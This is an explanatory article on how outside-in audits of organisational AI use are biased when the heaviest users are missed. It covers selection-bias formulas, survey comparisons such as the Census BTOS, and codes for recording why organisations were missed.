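# Correcting outside-in AI deployment audits when the heaviest AI users are missing

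## How missing the heaviest AI users distorts an audit

An outside-in audit of AI deployment estimates how many organisations use AI, or AI agents (software that carries out long tasks with little supervision), without needing those organisations' cooperation. The auditor may scan websites, read company filings, search public code for traces of AI tools, or use a vendor's records. The main alternative is to survey organisations, as the US Census Bureau regularly does with businesses. An outside-in audit can miss organisations that leave no evidence, just as a survey can miss those that don't respond.

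The auditor starts from a target list, the full list of organisations to measure, but rarely gets a valid reading for all of them. The published figure, or headline rate, is usually the share of AI users among the organisations with a reading. Missing organisations barely affect this rate if they use AI about as much as the measured ones, but if they are the heaviest users, the rate is too low. Measuring the other organisations more carefully will not reveal the error.

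### An audit of fifty banks

A prominent example in banking is the AI Index for Banks, which Evident (2026), a company that benchmarks AI in financial services, describes as an "outside-in" assessment based on public data. The fifth edition, from October 2026, ranks 50 of the world's largest banks on more than 70 indicators, which Evident's researchers and software collect from company reporting and third-party sources. The indicators fall under four weighted headings: talent (45%), innovation (30%), leadership (15%) and transparency (10%).

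An outside-in audit will underrate a bank that deploys a great deal of AI but publishes little about it. Evident's *Principles of Independence* presents the method as unbiased because it avoids the self-reporting of surveys. Avoiding surveys does keep banks from inflating their answers, but company reporting is self-reporting too. Evident's October ranking suggests that a bank can be better at building AI than at publicizing it. Capital One ranks first on talent and innovation but 40th of 50 on leadership, where Evident scores a firm's AI narrative, its public disclosures of AI uses and the returns it reports. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how much AI Capital One runs, because talent is not the same as use.

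The index ranks banks but does not give an adoption rate, though Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026) presented it as a league table of adoption. Evident's separate tracker of AI projects, which Evident says covers every publicly announced use at the 50 banks, comes closer to a headline rate. Finadium's *Evident* reported, from an earlier Evident review of 173 public uses, that nine banks had publicly disclosed deployments of AI agents. That is 18% of the 50 banks, and if the announcements were true, at least that share had deployed agents.

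Nobody outside the banks could say how far the real share was above the floor. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, Evident's chief executive, said in the same report that many banks hesitate to disclose impact assessments because of competitive sensitivity or regulatory scrutiny. She was talking about the returns on AI, but banks could keep a deployment entirely secret for the same reasons. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) reports that six banks announced their first use of agents in the second quarter of 2026. Some may have just started using agents, while others may have already been using them and just decided to disclose it.

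### Measured, missed, or wrongly recorded as a zero

An organisation on the target list is measured if the auditor obtains a valid reading, whether yes or no. It is missed if the auditor obtains no reading and records that. If the auditor obtains no reading but records "does not use AI", the entry is a false zero.

When a search finds nothing about AI in a company's filing, an auditor could easily mistake that for evidence that the company doesn't use AI. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched 33,064 filings by companies that belonged to the S&P 500 index of large US firms between 2017 and 2025, and kept passages about AI from only 4,115 of them, about 12%. Karasan treats the others, almost 29,000, as filings with no retrieved passage, "rather than as evidence that the firm does not use AI". Karasan also planted test sentences in the text to check that the search found the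 AI terms on its list. The study acknowledges that this check didn't show that the list covered all the ways a company might describe its AI.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives firms that never mention AI the lowest score. It uses a language model to rate each firm's annual report from 1 to 5, where 5 means that AI is used throughout the business. In 2025, 21% of firms scored 4 or 5, and 18% did not mention adopting AI. The paper uses annual reports partly because the law forbids materially false statements in them. That rule guards well against exaggeration but much less well against omission, because a firm that does not think its AI systems matter to investors can leave them out. It then gets the same score as a firm with no AI. Each silent firm that does run AI in production pushes the 21% further below the true share.

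Yu and colleagues check their scores against outside data. Industry averages correlate at 0.76 with answers to the Census Bureau's survey and, for 2025, at 0.87 with spending on AI products recorded by Ramp, a corporate card company. These strong correlations support the scores' ranking of industries but not their level, because the correlations would be just as high if every industry's score were too low by the same amount.

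Vendor records also produce false zeros. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, to US public companies. Their comparison group of "non-adopters" contains 11,784 stock-market tickers with no matching account. They note that the label "does not imply that they use no AI products", since a firm may buy from another provider or reach ChatGPT some other way. The label works for a study of one product's customers, but in an audit of AI use, every firm in that group that relied on a competitor's model would be a false zero.

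The same thing happens in public code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies that detect AI agents from configuration files, branch names and the notes that tools attach to code changes. One study identified users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among 16,000 scientists by the credit line that the tool adds by default. Scientists who remove the line or never publish code look like non-users.

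False zeros always lower the rate, because they add to the denominator but not to the numerator. They also hide the problem, because an audit full of them appears to have measured everybody.

### The size of the error

The running example is an invented audit of 500 organisations, 100 in technology and finance and 400 in other sectors. The auditor wants to know what share uses AI agents and obtains valid readings for 400 of the 500. The last column below is assumed to be true for this example, and a real auditor would never see it.

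| Group | On the target list | Measured | Measured and using agents | Missed | Missed and using agents (scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and finance | 100 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Other sectors | 400 | 350 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 80 | 100 | 60 |

The headline rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%, but the true rate is 140 out of 500, or 28%. The auditor has reached 80% of the organisations but found only 57% of the users. If the auditor had entered the 100 missed organisations as non-users, the published figure would have been 80 out of 500, or 16%.

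A short derivation shows where the eight points come from. Let *m* be the share of the target list that the audit missed. The true rate is an average of the rates in the two parts of the list, each weighted by its size:

true rate = (1 − *m*) × measured rate + *m* × missed rate

The headline rate is the measured rate alone. Subtract the true rate from it, and most of the terms cancel:

headline rate − true rate = *m* × (measured rate − missed rate)

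In the running example, the audit missed a fifth of the list (*m* = 0.2), the measured rate is 20% and the missed rate is 60%. The selection bias of the headline rate is 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.08, so the headline rate is eight percentage points too low. The auditor knows *m* and the measured rate, but not the missed rate.

Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades, applying it to people who do not answer rather than organisations that leave no evidence. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper apply it to an invented survey of household spending on clothing, in which respondents spend an average of 201 dollars a quarter.

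| Share not responding | Average spending of non-respondents (dollars) | Error in the respondents' average (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 228 | −1.35 |
| 5% | 501 | −15.00 |
| 40% | 228 | −10.80 |
| 40% | 501 | −120.00 |

In the middle rows, which matter most for judging an audit, a survey that lost 40% of its sample comes closer to the truth than one that lost 5%, because the people it lost were more like the people it kept. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't respond and the measured bias. It also describes a comparison of two polls, with response rates of 25% and 50%, in which 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable.

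Rules of thumb about coverage can mislead in the other direction too. According to the National Research Council, US government guidance requires an analysis of bias when a survey expects a response rate below 80%. The invented audit reached exactly 80%, so it would not have needed that analysis, even though its headline rate was wrong by more than a quarter of the true value.

### Why a larger audit does not help

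The formula contains a share and a gap between two rates, but no count of organisations. If every count in the running example were 100 times larger, the auditor would measure 40,000 of 50,000 organisations, and the headline rate would still be 20% and the true rate 28%.

A larger audit does make the auditor feel more certain. The usual 95% confidence interval treats the measured organisations as a random draw from a large population. For 80 AI users among 400 organisations, it runs from about 16% to 24%. For 8,000 among 40,000, it runs from 19.6% to 20.4%. Neither interval contains the true rate, although the larger audit appears ten times as precise.

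The statistician Xiao-Li Meng put the same error into a form that shows what goes wrong. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples that nobody drew at random, gives the exact expression as a product of three terms. In an audit's terms it reads:

headline rate − true rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

*f* is the share of the list that the audit measured, and *σ* is the standard deviation of AI use across the whole list, which is largest when half the organisations use AI. *ρ* is the correlation between having a valid reading and using AI, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero on average under simple random sampling. In the running example, *f* is 0.8, *σ* is 0.449 and *ρ* is −0.356, so the product is −0.08, as before.

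Because of that correlation, the audit's 400 readings give the same typical error as measuring every organisation in a random sample of about 30 from the 500.

The error relative to that of a simple random sample of the same size also grows with the length of the list. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a 2024 US election poll, shows that this ratio equals *ρ* times the square root of one less than the population. The ratio is about 8 for the invented audit and about 80 for the version 100 times as large. Meng calls this growth the Law of Large Populations. Meng's Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", is a related warning about how little a large but skewed sample is worth.

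*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives a real example, comparing two surveys in India with official records of first vaccine doses between May and September 2021. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 replies and overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, even after weighting. The smaller had a median of 2,700 and overstated it by 14. The comparison shows that 25,000 replies did not prevent a large error, but not that the larger sample made the error worse, because the surveys also differed in design.

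### Why organisations go missing

The auditor cannot see the missed rate, so any correction depends on an assumption about why organisations are missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. Its abstract uses the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random". Statisticians now usually sort the cases into three named categories.

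Data are missing completely at random when, in the words of *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, "the probability of being missing is the same for all cases". Suppose a fault on the auditor's server deletes a random fifth of the website scans. Every organisation, whether or not it uses AI, had the same chance of losing its scan. The remaining organisations are then a random sample of the list, and the headline rate is wrong only by chance.

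Data are missing at random when the chance of going missing depends only on characteristics the auditor knows. Despite the similar name, this is a weaker condition than missing completely at random. Suppose security systems block the scanner more often at banks than at retailers, but equally often at banks that use agents and banks that don't. If banks are more likely than retailers to use agents, the headline rate will be too low. But the measured banks still fairly represent the missed ones, so the auditor can correct the rate.

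Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when an organisation's AI use affects the chance that its data are missing, even among organisations alike in every known characteristic. Suppose the banks furthest ahead run their agents on internal systems, behind a login, while the banks that are only experimenting put a chatbot on the home page. The scanner then misses the heavy users, so whether a bank is missing depends on how much it uses AI.

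In the running example, the audit missed 45 of the 75 technology and finance organisations that use agents (60%) and 5 of the 25 that do not (20%). In the other sectors, it missed 23% of the users and 10% of the non-users. Controlling for sector therefore does not remove the link between using agents and being missed by the audit.

The auditor cannot tell from the measured organisations whether the missed ones resemble them. The records would show 30 users among 50 in technology and finance, and 50 among 350 elsewhere, either way. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) faces the same problem with usage logs from AI platforms. The logs describe only the people who use the platform, and reweighting them by occupation corrects only for selection that shows up in occupations. Correcting for the rest requires data that cover both users and non-users.

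The classification also depends on what the auditor knows. If organisations with many engineers were both more likely to use agents and harder to scan, and nothing else linked agent use to difficulty of scanning, the data would be MNAR for an auditor who knew only each organisation's sector, but missing at random for one who also knew its number of engineers. One audit can also lose organisations in several ways, some harmless and some not, so it is useful to record how each one went missing.

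### When the error runs the other way

Under the formula, the headline rate can be either too low or too high. It is too high if the missed organisations use AI less than the measured ones. If only 5 of the 100 missed organisations in the running example used agents, the headline rate would be too high by 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.05), or three percentage points, and the true rate would be 17%.

An audit can also overrepresent heavy AI users when they are easier to see than other users. The National Research Council notes a similar problem in surveys of volunteering. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates contain too many volunteers. The difference persists within demographic groups, and the usual statistical adjustments cannot remove it. These data are also missing not at random (MNAR), but the bias is in the opposite direction from that of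 an audit that misses heavy users.

Companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to advertise it. Only 5% of the technology firms that Yu and colleagues scored made no mention of adopting AI in 2025, compared with 18% of all firms. If an auditor treated all the silent firms as missing data and dropped them, technology firms would make up more of the remaining set, and the share of firms scoring 4 or 5 would rise from 21% to about 26%. The 21% is about right if the silent firms have little AI in production, and the 26% is better if they use AI as much as the rest. If they use it more, both figures are too low. Company filings are not enough to determine which is true, though it seems unlikely that energy firms and utilities, about half of which are silent, use AI as heavily as software companies.

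Talk about AI can inflate a measured rate of AI use in a second way, unrelated to missing organisations. Karasan found that between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages per 100 filings grew 6.3-fold, while passages that reported AI in actual operation grew 3.3-fold. An auditor who counted any mention as use would record a growing number of false positives, which could offset or outweigh the missed users.

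Large firms could bias a real audit in either direction. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research, than those that had not. Large companies publish more, which makes their AI easier to find, but they also build more of their own systems and have more to protect, which may make it harder to find.

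## Choosing which rate to estimate and for which organisations

Large organisations also complicate an audit because the same readings give different rates depending on whether the auditor weights each organisation equally or by the number of people who work there. Auditors therefore need to specify which rate they are estimating before they correct it.

The simplest rate is the share of organisations that use AI, which counts every organisation equally regardless of size. The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. A third rate is the share of workers who use AI themselves.

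To see how far these rates can differ, suppose that 20 of the 500 organisations in the invented audit have 10,000 workers each and the other 480 have 100 each. All 20 large organisations use agents, but the audit missed 12 of them. Suppose also that 30% of workers use agents in every organisation that has them.

| Rate | True value | Measured organisations only | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
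| Organisations that use agents | 28% | 20% | −8 |
| Workers whose employer uses agents | 85% | 73% | −12 |
| Workers who use agents | 26% | 22% | −4 |

The audit missed 20% of the organisations but 52% of the workers. The selection-bias formula still holds for the second row if *m* is the missed share of workers and both rates are weighted by employment. The bias is then 0.52 × (0.73 − 0.97), or about −0.12, so adding the first row's eight-point correction to the 73% would give too low a rate.

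### Three US rates for late 2025

Published figures diverge just as widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives, the employment-weighted rate was 78% for any AI and 54% for large language models.

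Allen recommends BTOS for the share of businesses using AI, the population survey for the share of workers using it, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. An outside-in audit that reports "AI adoption" without saying which of these it means can look far too low or far too high, depending on which survey a reader compares it with.

The rates also constrain one another. The share of workers who use AI at work cannot exceed the share whose employer has at least one such worker. The 41% and the 78% are well within this limit, but the BTOS data only just meet it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of BTOS questions from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. That is consistent with 41% of all workers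 using generative AI only if practically everybody at those firms uses it. British businesses that had adopted AI in 2025 reported that 30% of their staff used it on average, according to *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

BTOS leaves out farms and businesses with no employees, but that difference in population seems too small to explain the gap. Either firms understate what their workers do or workers overstate it. Allen doubts that AI use hidden from employers still matters much, because executives report such high rates, but this argument depends on the executive survey being accurate.

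### How much weighting explains

Allen thinks the spread arises mainly because the surveys count different units and draw different samples. The table combines Allen's breakdown of firms by size with BTOS rates for autumn 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged these rates over the six surveys to 4 October. The rate for the smallest class is the simple average of the rates for four narrower bands, a shortcut Allen also takes.

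| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Share of BTOS replies | Share of executive survey replies | BTOS rate of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives a rate of 23%, and weighting it by the share of workers gives 34%. The 11-point difference comes from the weights, because the answers are the same.

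No weighting by firm size could lift these BTOS answers above 41%, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest component. For late 2025, Bonney and colleagues report that weighting by employment raised the rate from 18% to 32%, which closed 14 of the 60 points between BTOS and the executive survey. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the employment-weighted rate reached only 60% to 70%.

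Sample composition adds little to this, because the executive survey's published rate is already weighted. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27% of its replies but employ 56% of workers, so each of their replies has to count about twice.

Roughly three quarters of the gap must therefore come from what the surveys asked, whom they asked and who replied. Allen suggests that businesses answering BTOS may think only of substantial uses, that executives may know more about their firms, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use. Nonresponse could also matter, since only about 20,000 of the 200,000 firms contacted for each BTOS survey reply. An auditor who finds a rate of 30% among large firms has no single correct benchmark to compare it with.

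### When the question changes

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the measured rate rising from about 10% to about 17%. Under the old question the rate had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September, so real growth during the changeover probably accounts for less than one point of the seven-point rise.

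This error arose because the Bureau measured a narrower quantity in October than in November, not because organisations were missing. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no in October and yes in November. Its October answer was valid for the narrower quantity, so it was not a false zero. Neither reweighting the October replies nor getting every business to reply would have counted such firms as AI users.

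The size of the jump varied too much to convert one definition into another with a multiplier. Allen reports a rise of 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points) and of 47% in professional services (10.6 points). The St. Louis Fed tried a multiplier based on Europe, where the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applying this multiplier to the US rate of 7% in early 2025 gave a prediction of 34%, but the rate measured with the new US question was half that.

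The economists at the St. Louis Fed suspect that part of the remaining difference comes from the form of the European question, which lists eight AI technologies, while BTOS has one general question. The European survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from BTOS made little difference.

An outside-in auditor has an advantage over a survey office here because the auditor can reread the evidence. If the auditor records what each source showed, such as a customer-service chatbot or a fraud model in production, rather than just "yes", they can calculate the rate under a second definition by recounting the records. Comparing the two rates for the same organisations isolates the effect of the definition.

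### BTOS after the "Super Intelligence" order

The BTOS rate has kept rising under the broader question, from 17.3% of employer businesses in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Then the Bureau changed the wording again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reports that the order covers federal agencies' correspondence, websites and reports, and defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of AI.

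Willison found in the BTOS files that, since the collection that began on 19 October, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The question's examples have also changed, from a list that included machine learning and voice recognition in November 2025 to one that includes generative SI for marketing and SI-powered forecasting. For a business unsure whether its software counts, the new examples may matter more than the new name.

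The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, which average 24.6%, the same as the last result under the old wording. The rate had been rising by a little over half a point per survey since late July, and if that had continued, the two results would have been about 25.2% and 25.7%. The new wording may therefore have lowered the measured rate by a little under a point. But two results are too few to tell, because each survey goes to a different group of businesses and the rate has moved by more than a point between surveys with no change in the question (it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% early in 2026).

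The order is a more immediate problem for an outside-in audit of federal agencies. An auditor who searches agency documents for "AI" will start recording false zeros as the agencies change their vocabulary, and the apparent fall in use will not be evidence of what they run.

### Surveys of executives and of British businesses

Surveys of senior executives give the highest firm-level rates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to encourage replies. They report that 69% of firms use AI. Two thirds of the executives personally used it, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect so far on employment or productivity.

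The 69% from Yotzov and colleagues is not directly comparable with the Census Bureau's 18%, although their abstract calls it a share of firms. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference to the survey's weighting of replies, but the BTOS figures by firm size suggest that weighting explains less of it. The executives describe light use, which better fits Allen's suggestion about substantial uses. A finance director who occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot might say yes to Yotzov and colleagues, while a colleague filling in BTOS says no.

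Britain has two official series on AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year.

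The 16% from DSIT's 2025 survey is a weighted estimate. DSIT's contractors called 38,983 businesses from a commercial database and completed 3,500 interviews, a response rate of 9%. They oversampled large businesses and likely AI users, then weighted the results by size and sector, so that 318 interviews with large businesses counted as 62. Of the businesses interviewed, 700 (20%) used AI. Weighting lowered this to 16%, because DSIT was estimating the share of businesses that use AI.

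DSIT also identified a form of selection that such weights cannot correct. In test interviews, some businesses that did not use AI felt the survey was irrelevant to them when the introduction mentioned AI. If they had hung up, AI users would have been overrepresented even among businesses of the same size and sector. DSIT rewrote the introduction to refer to technology in general, and a trial of 50 interviews suggested that this helped.

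The other British series comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that the ONS adoption rate rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. The ONS counts businesses with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology, while DSIT's 2025 survey included businesses with five or more. The ONS figure dates from June, and DSIT's 32% from the winter and spring. Given these differences, the three-point gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

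### Unit, threshold and date

An auditor has to make the same decisions as these survey offices, preferably before looking at any readings, so that the results cannot influence the choices.

The unit is what counts as one organisation. For its *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, DSIT questioned one senior person at each enterprise's head office, on behalf of the whole enterprise. An outside-in audit could instead list subsidiaries separately. Suppose that ten of the 140 agent users in the invented audit each consist of ten subsidiaries, and that only one subsidiary in each group runs agents. Listing the subsidiaries separately increases the number of organisations from 500 to 590 but leaves the number of users at 140, so the true rate falls from 28% to 24%. The auditor also needs a rule for whether a parent's disclosure counts for its subsidiaries, because annual reports usually describe the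 parent, while a website may describe one brand.

The threshold is the least AI use that counts as a yes. In the population survey that Allen cites, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day of that week. The word "agent" covers an even wider range. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 7% of AI adopters, or about 1% of all businesses, used "agentic AI", but the glossary listed robotic process automation as an example. Much robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, which an audit of AI agents would probably exclude.

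A stricter threshold changes which organisations are missing as well as the rate. An audit might have nearly complete readings for "any AI" but very poor ones for agents on internal systems, so the auditor should work out the missed share separately for each threshold.

The date matters because AI use is growing quickly. The BTOS rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between November 2025 and early October 2026. An annual report published in March mostly covers the previous year, while a website scan covers only the day of the scan. Comparing evidence from different dates therefore mixes growth with differences between organisations. This is a particular problem when an auditor returns six months later to the organisations that were hardest to measure, because some of their higher use would be growth since the first audit. Recording the date of each piece of evidence at least makes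 the problem visible.

With these choices, the invented audit aims to estimate the share of the 500 parent organisations on the list, each counted once, that had at least one AI agent in regular use on 30 June 2026.

### Organisations that never reach the list

The remaining choice is which organisations to put on the target list, because its sector mix alone can change the rate. In May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 39.7% in the information sector, around 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. A list made up of equal numbers of information and retail firms would show about 27%, even with perfect measurement.

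Lists also leave organisations out. The ONS said in reply to a freedom of information request that the list behind its business survey excludes finance and insurance, which is among the heaviest users of AI in the United States. This has little effect on the share of businesses using AI, because financial firms are few. In DSIT's 2025 survey, finance and real estate made up about 5% of businesses after weighting and had a rate of 21%, compared with 16% overall. Removing them would lower the overall rate by about 0.3 points. The same omission could lower an employment-weighted rate, or the rate in an audit of large firms alone, by much more.

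Private AI companies are especially easy to leave out. Karasan, Yu and colleagues, and Chatterji and colleagues all worked from lists of public companies, which exclude private companies even if their whole business is building AI agents. Older lists also miss newer companies. Allen cites research that found a jump in the creation of AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT launched, and a database compiled before then contains none of those businesses. Minimum size requirements exclude more companies. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and a list that starts at five, as DSIT's did, omits every AI start-up below that size.

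Suppose the auditor of the 500 organisations wanted to describe a population that also includes 25 private AI companies, all of which use agents. The true rate is 28% for the list and 165 out of 525, or 31%, for that population. The formula for missed organisations also gives this error if *m* is replaced by the share of the population left off the list, since 25/525 × (0.28 − 1) is about −0.03. These three points add to the eight that the audit loses by missing listed organisations.

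The auditor can estimate what a missed organisation would have shown from its row in the audit's records, which gives its name, sector and perhaps size. An unlisted organisation has no row to estimate from, and its absence doesn't change the audit's calculated coverage, which remains 400 out of 500, or 80%, although those 400 are 76% of the population the auditor wanted to describe.

The auditor can look for organisations missing from the list by checking it against a source compiled in another way, such as a company register or a record of start-up investments, and adding any that belong. Where no such source exists, the auditor should claim only "28% of these 500 listed companies" rather than "28% of companies", because the later corrections can't support the broader claim.

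## Recording how each organisation was missed

Every organisation on the target list has a row in the audit's records. If the auditor learned nothing about an organisation, its row should hold a short code for the reason. A blank would lose the reason, and a zero would record that the organisation uses no AI, which the auditor hasn't established. The reason is worth keeping because it is sometimes evidence about AI use. An organisation that keeps all its software behind a login may be one of the heaviest AI users on the list, whereas a website being down on the day of the scan isn't evidence either way.

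### Six codes

An auditor can cover almost every case with six codes.

| Code | What happened | What it implies about AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reading | The auditor read a source that would normally show AI use | Yes or no, as read |
| Blocked | The website refused the auditor's request | Unknown, though size, sector and web provider may link blocking to AI use |
| Unreachable | The connection failed, or no usable document exists | Usually nothing |
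| Not visible from outside | The auditor read the public material, but this type of AI use would not appear in it | Unknown, and may include heavy internal use |
| Silent | The organisation published a document where it could have reported AI use and did not | Weak evidence of no use, stronger if it had a duty or an incentive to report |
| Excluded | The auditor decided not to measure the organisation | Nothing, unless the reason for excluding it is related to AI use |

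"Silent" and "not visible from outside" are easy to confuse because in both cases the auditor read a source and found no mention of AI. They differ in whether the source would have mentioned AI if the organisation used it. A listed company that had built its business on AI would probably say so in its annual report, so a report that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence of no use. A bank's home page wouldn't normally describe an internal fraud-checking agent, so finding no mention of AI there is no evidence either way.

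A valid no is the hardest entry to justify. Organisations rarely announce that they have no AI, so nearly every no in an outside-in audit comes from a search that found nothing. The auditor needs a rule for how thorough that search must be, and should write it down before seeing any readings. In the invented audit, a no requires either a statement by the organisation that it does not use agents, or two complete sources of a type in which similar organisations do report using agents. All 320 recorded non-users meet the rule. To test such a rule, the auditor can apply the same search to organisations already known to use agents, leaving out the document that revealed each one. If the search finds 90 out of 100, a no from it is worth recording, but if it finds only 50, many of the noes are probably false zeros.

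Most organisations have several sources, and the auditor should code each one separately. Suppose an insurer's website blocks the scanner, its annual report doesn't mention agents, and it publishes no source code. Recording only "silent" would hide that the auditor never saw the website. A workable rule for the organisation as a whole is to record a yes if any source gives a valid yes, and otherwise to use the code of the source most likely to have shown agents.

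The 100 missed organisations in the invented audit break down as follows.

| Code | Technology and finance | Other sectors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Unreachable | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Not visible from outside | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Silent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Excluded | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All missed | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the auditor had counted the 30 silent organisations as non-users, the headline rate would have been 80 out of 430, or 18.6%. Also counting the 25 whose agents would not be visible would lower it to 80 out of 455, or 17.6%, and counting all 100 would give the 16% calculated earlier. Each step moves the rate further from the true 28%.

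The breakdown also shows where missing users are likely to be. Technology and finance account for two thirds of the blocked organisations and nearly three quarters of those not visible from outside, and 30 of the 50 measured organisations in these sectors use agents. Most of the silent organisations are in other sectors, where one in seven measured organisations uses agents.

### Blocked and unreachable websites

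Websites increasingly try to detect and block automated visitors, including an auditor's scanner. To measure how often they succeed, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited the home pages of 10,000 of the most popular websites from a data centre in Nuremberg. They visited each site with two browsers, each in two display modes, and counted a "soft block" whenever the server returned one of three error codes that commonly signal a refusal. The soft-block rate was 15% in one of the four configurations and about 7% in each of the others. The share of sites a web scan misses therefore depends partly on the auditor's browser configuration, which should be recorded with the result.

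1,554 sites blocked at least one configuration. Gundelach and colleagues attribute the blocking at 82% of these sites to bot detection. At 59%, the response carried the signature of a known bot-detection vendor, and another 23% blocked some configurations and admitted others. The remaining 18% blocked every configuration that received a response, so their owners may instead have restricted access by country or misconfigured a server.

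Block rates varied widely by provider but hardly at all with a site's popularity. They were 37% for sites using Cloudflare and 26% for sites using Akamai, two companies that deliver web pages for site owners and sell bot detection. The rate was 16% for sites hosted by Amazon and 5% for those hosted by Google.

Unreachable sites were more common than blocked ones. In each configuration, about 2,100 to 2,450 of the 10,000 sites failed because of faults in the domain name, the security certificate or the connection. An audit of organisations should find fewer unreachable sites, because lists of popular domains include many addresses, such as advertising servers, that nobody visits as a website.

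The two codes can be hard to tell apart because a generic error page could mean either a refusal or a broken server. Of the 110 sites behind Akamai that blocked a visit, 103 returned a response without any vendor's signature, which is consistent with Akamai serving generic error pages. A second visit some days later helps, because refusals usually outlast temporary faults. In another large scan, from October 2026, 98.6% of refusals recurred on a second visit four to five days later.

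Few studies based on web crawls report how often their crawlers were blocked. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 papers based on automated crawls, published between 2020 and 2025 at leading security, privacy and web-measurement venues. Of these, 83% did not discuss blocking, and only 5% gave a block rate. Some of the papers that did not discuss it may have had no blocking to report, but a reader cannot tell which. The survey's coding method is also a good model for an audit. The first author coded every paper and a second author independently coded 20 of them. They disagreed on 16 of 260 entries and settled these by discussion. An auditor could likewise have a second person code a quarter of the missed organisations without seeing the first person's codes.

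### Whether blocked sites differ from the rest

Gundelach and colleagues measured how many sites a scan loses but not the direction of the resulting bias. To measure the direction, they would have needed to know what human visitors see on the sites that blocked the scanner.

*Beyond the Crawl* (2025), by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, provides such a comparison for one trait, browser fingerprinting, in which a site identifies visitors by the technical characteristics of their browsers. Thirty participants contributed data from ten weeks of real browsing across 3,000 popular websites. Automated crawls missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites that the participants encountered, mainly because crawlers could not log in, could not get past bot detection, or did not do the things that trigger a fingerprinting script. The crawls therefore found about 55% of these sites, close to the 57%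 of agent users that the invented audit found.

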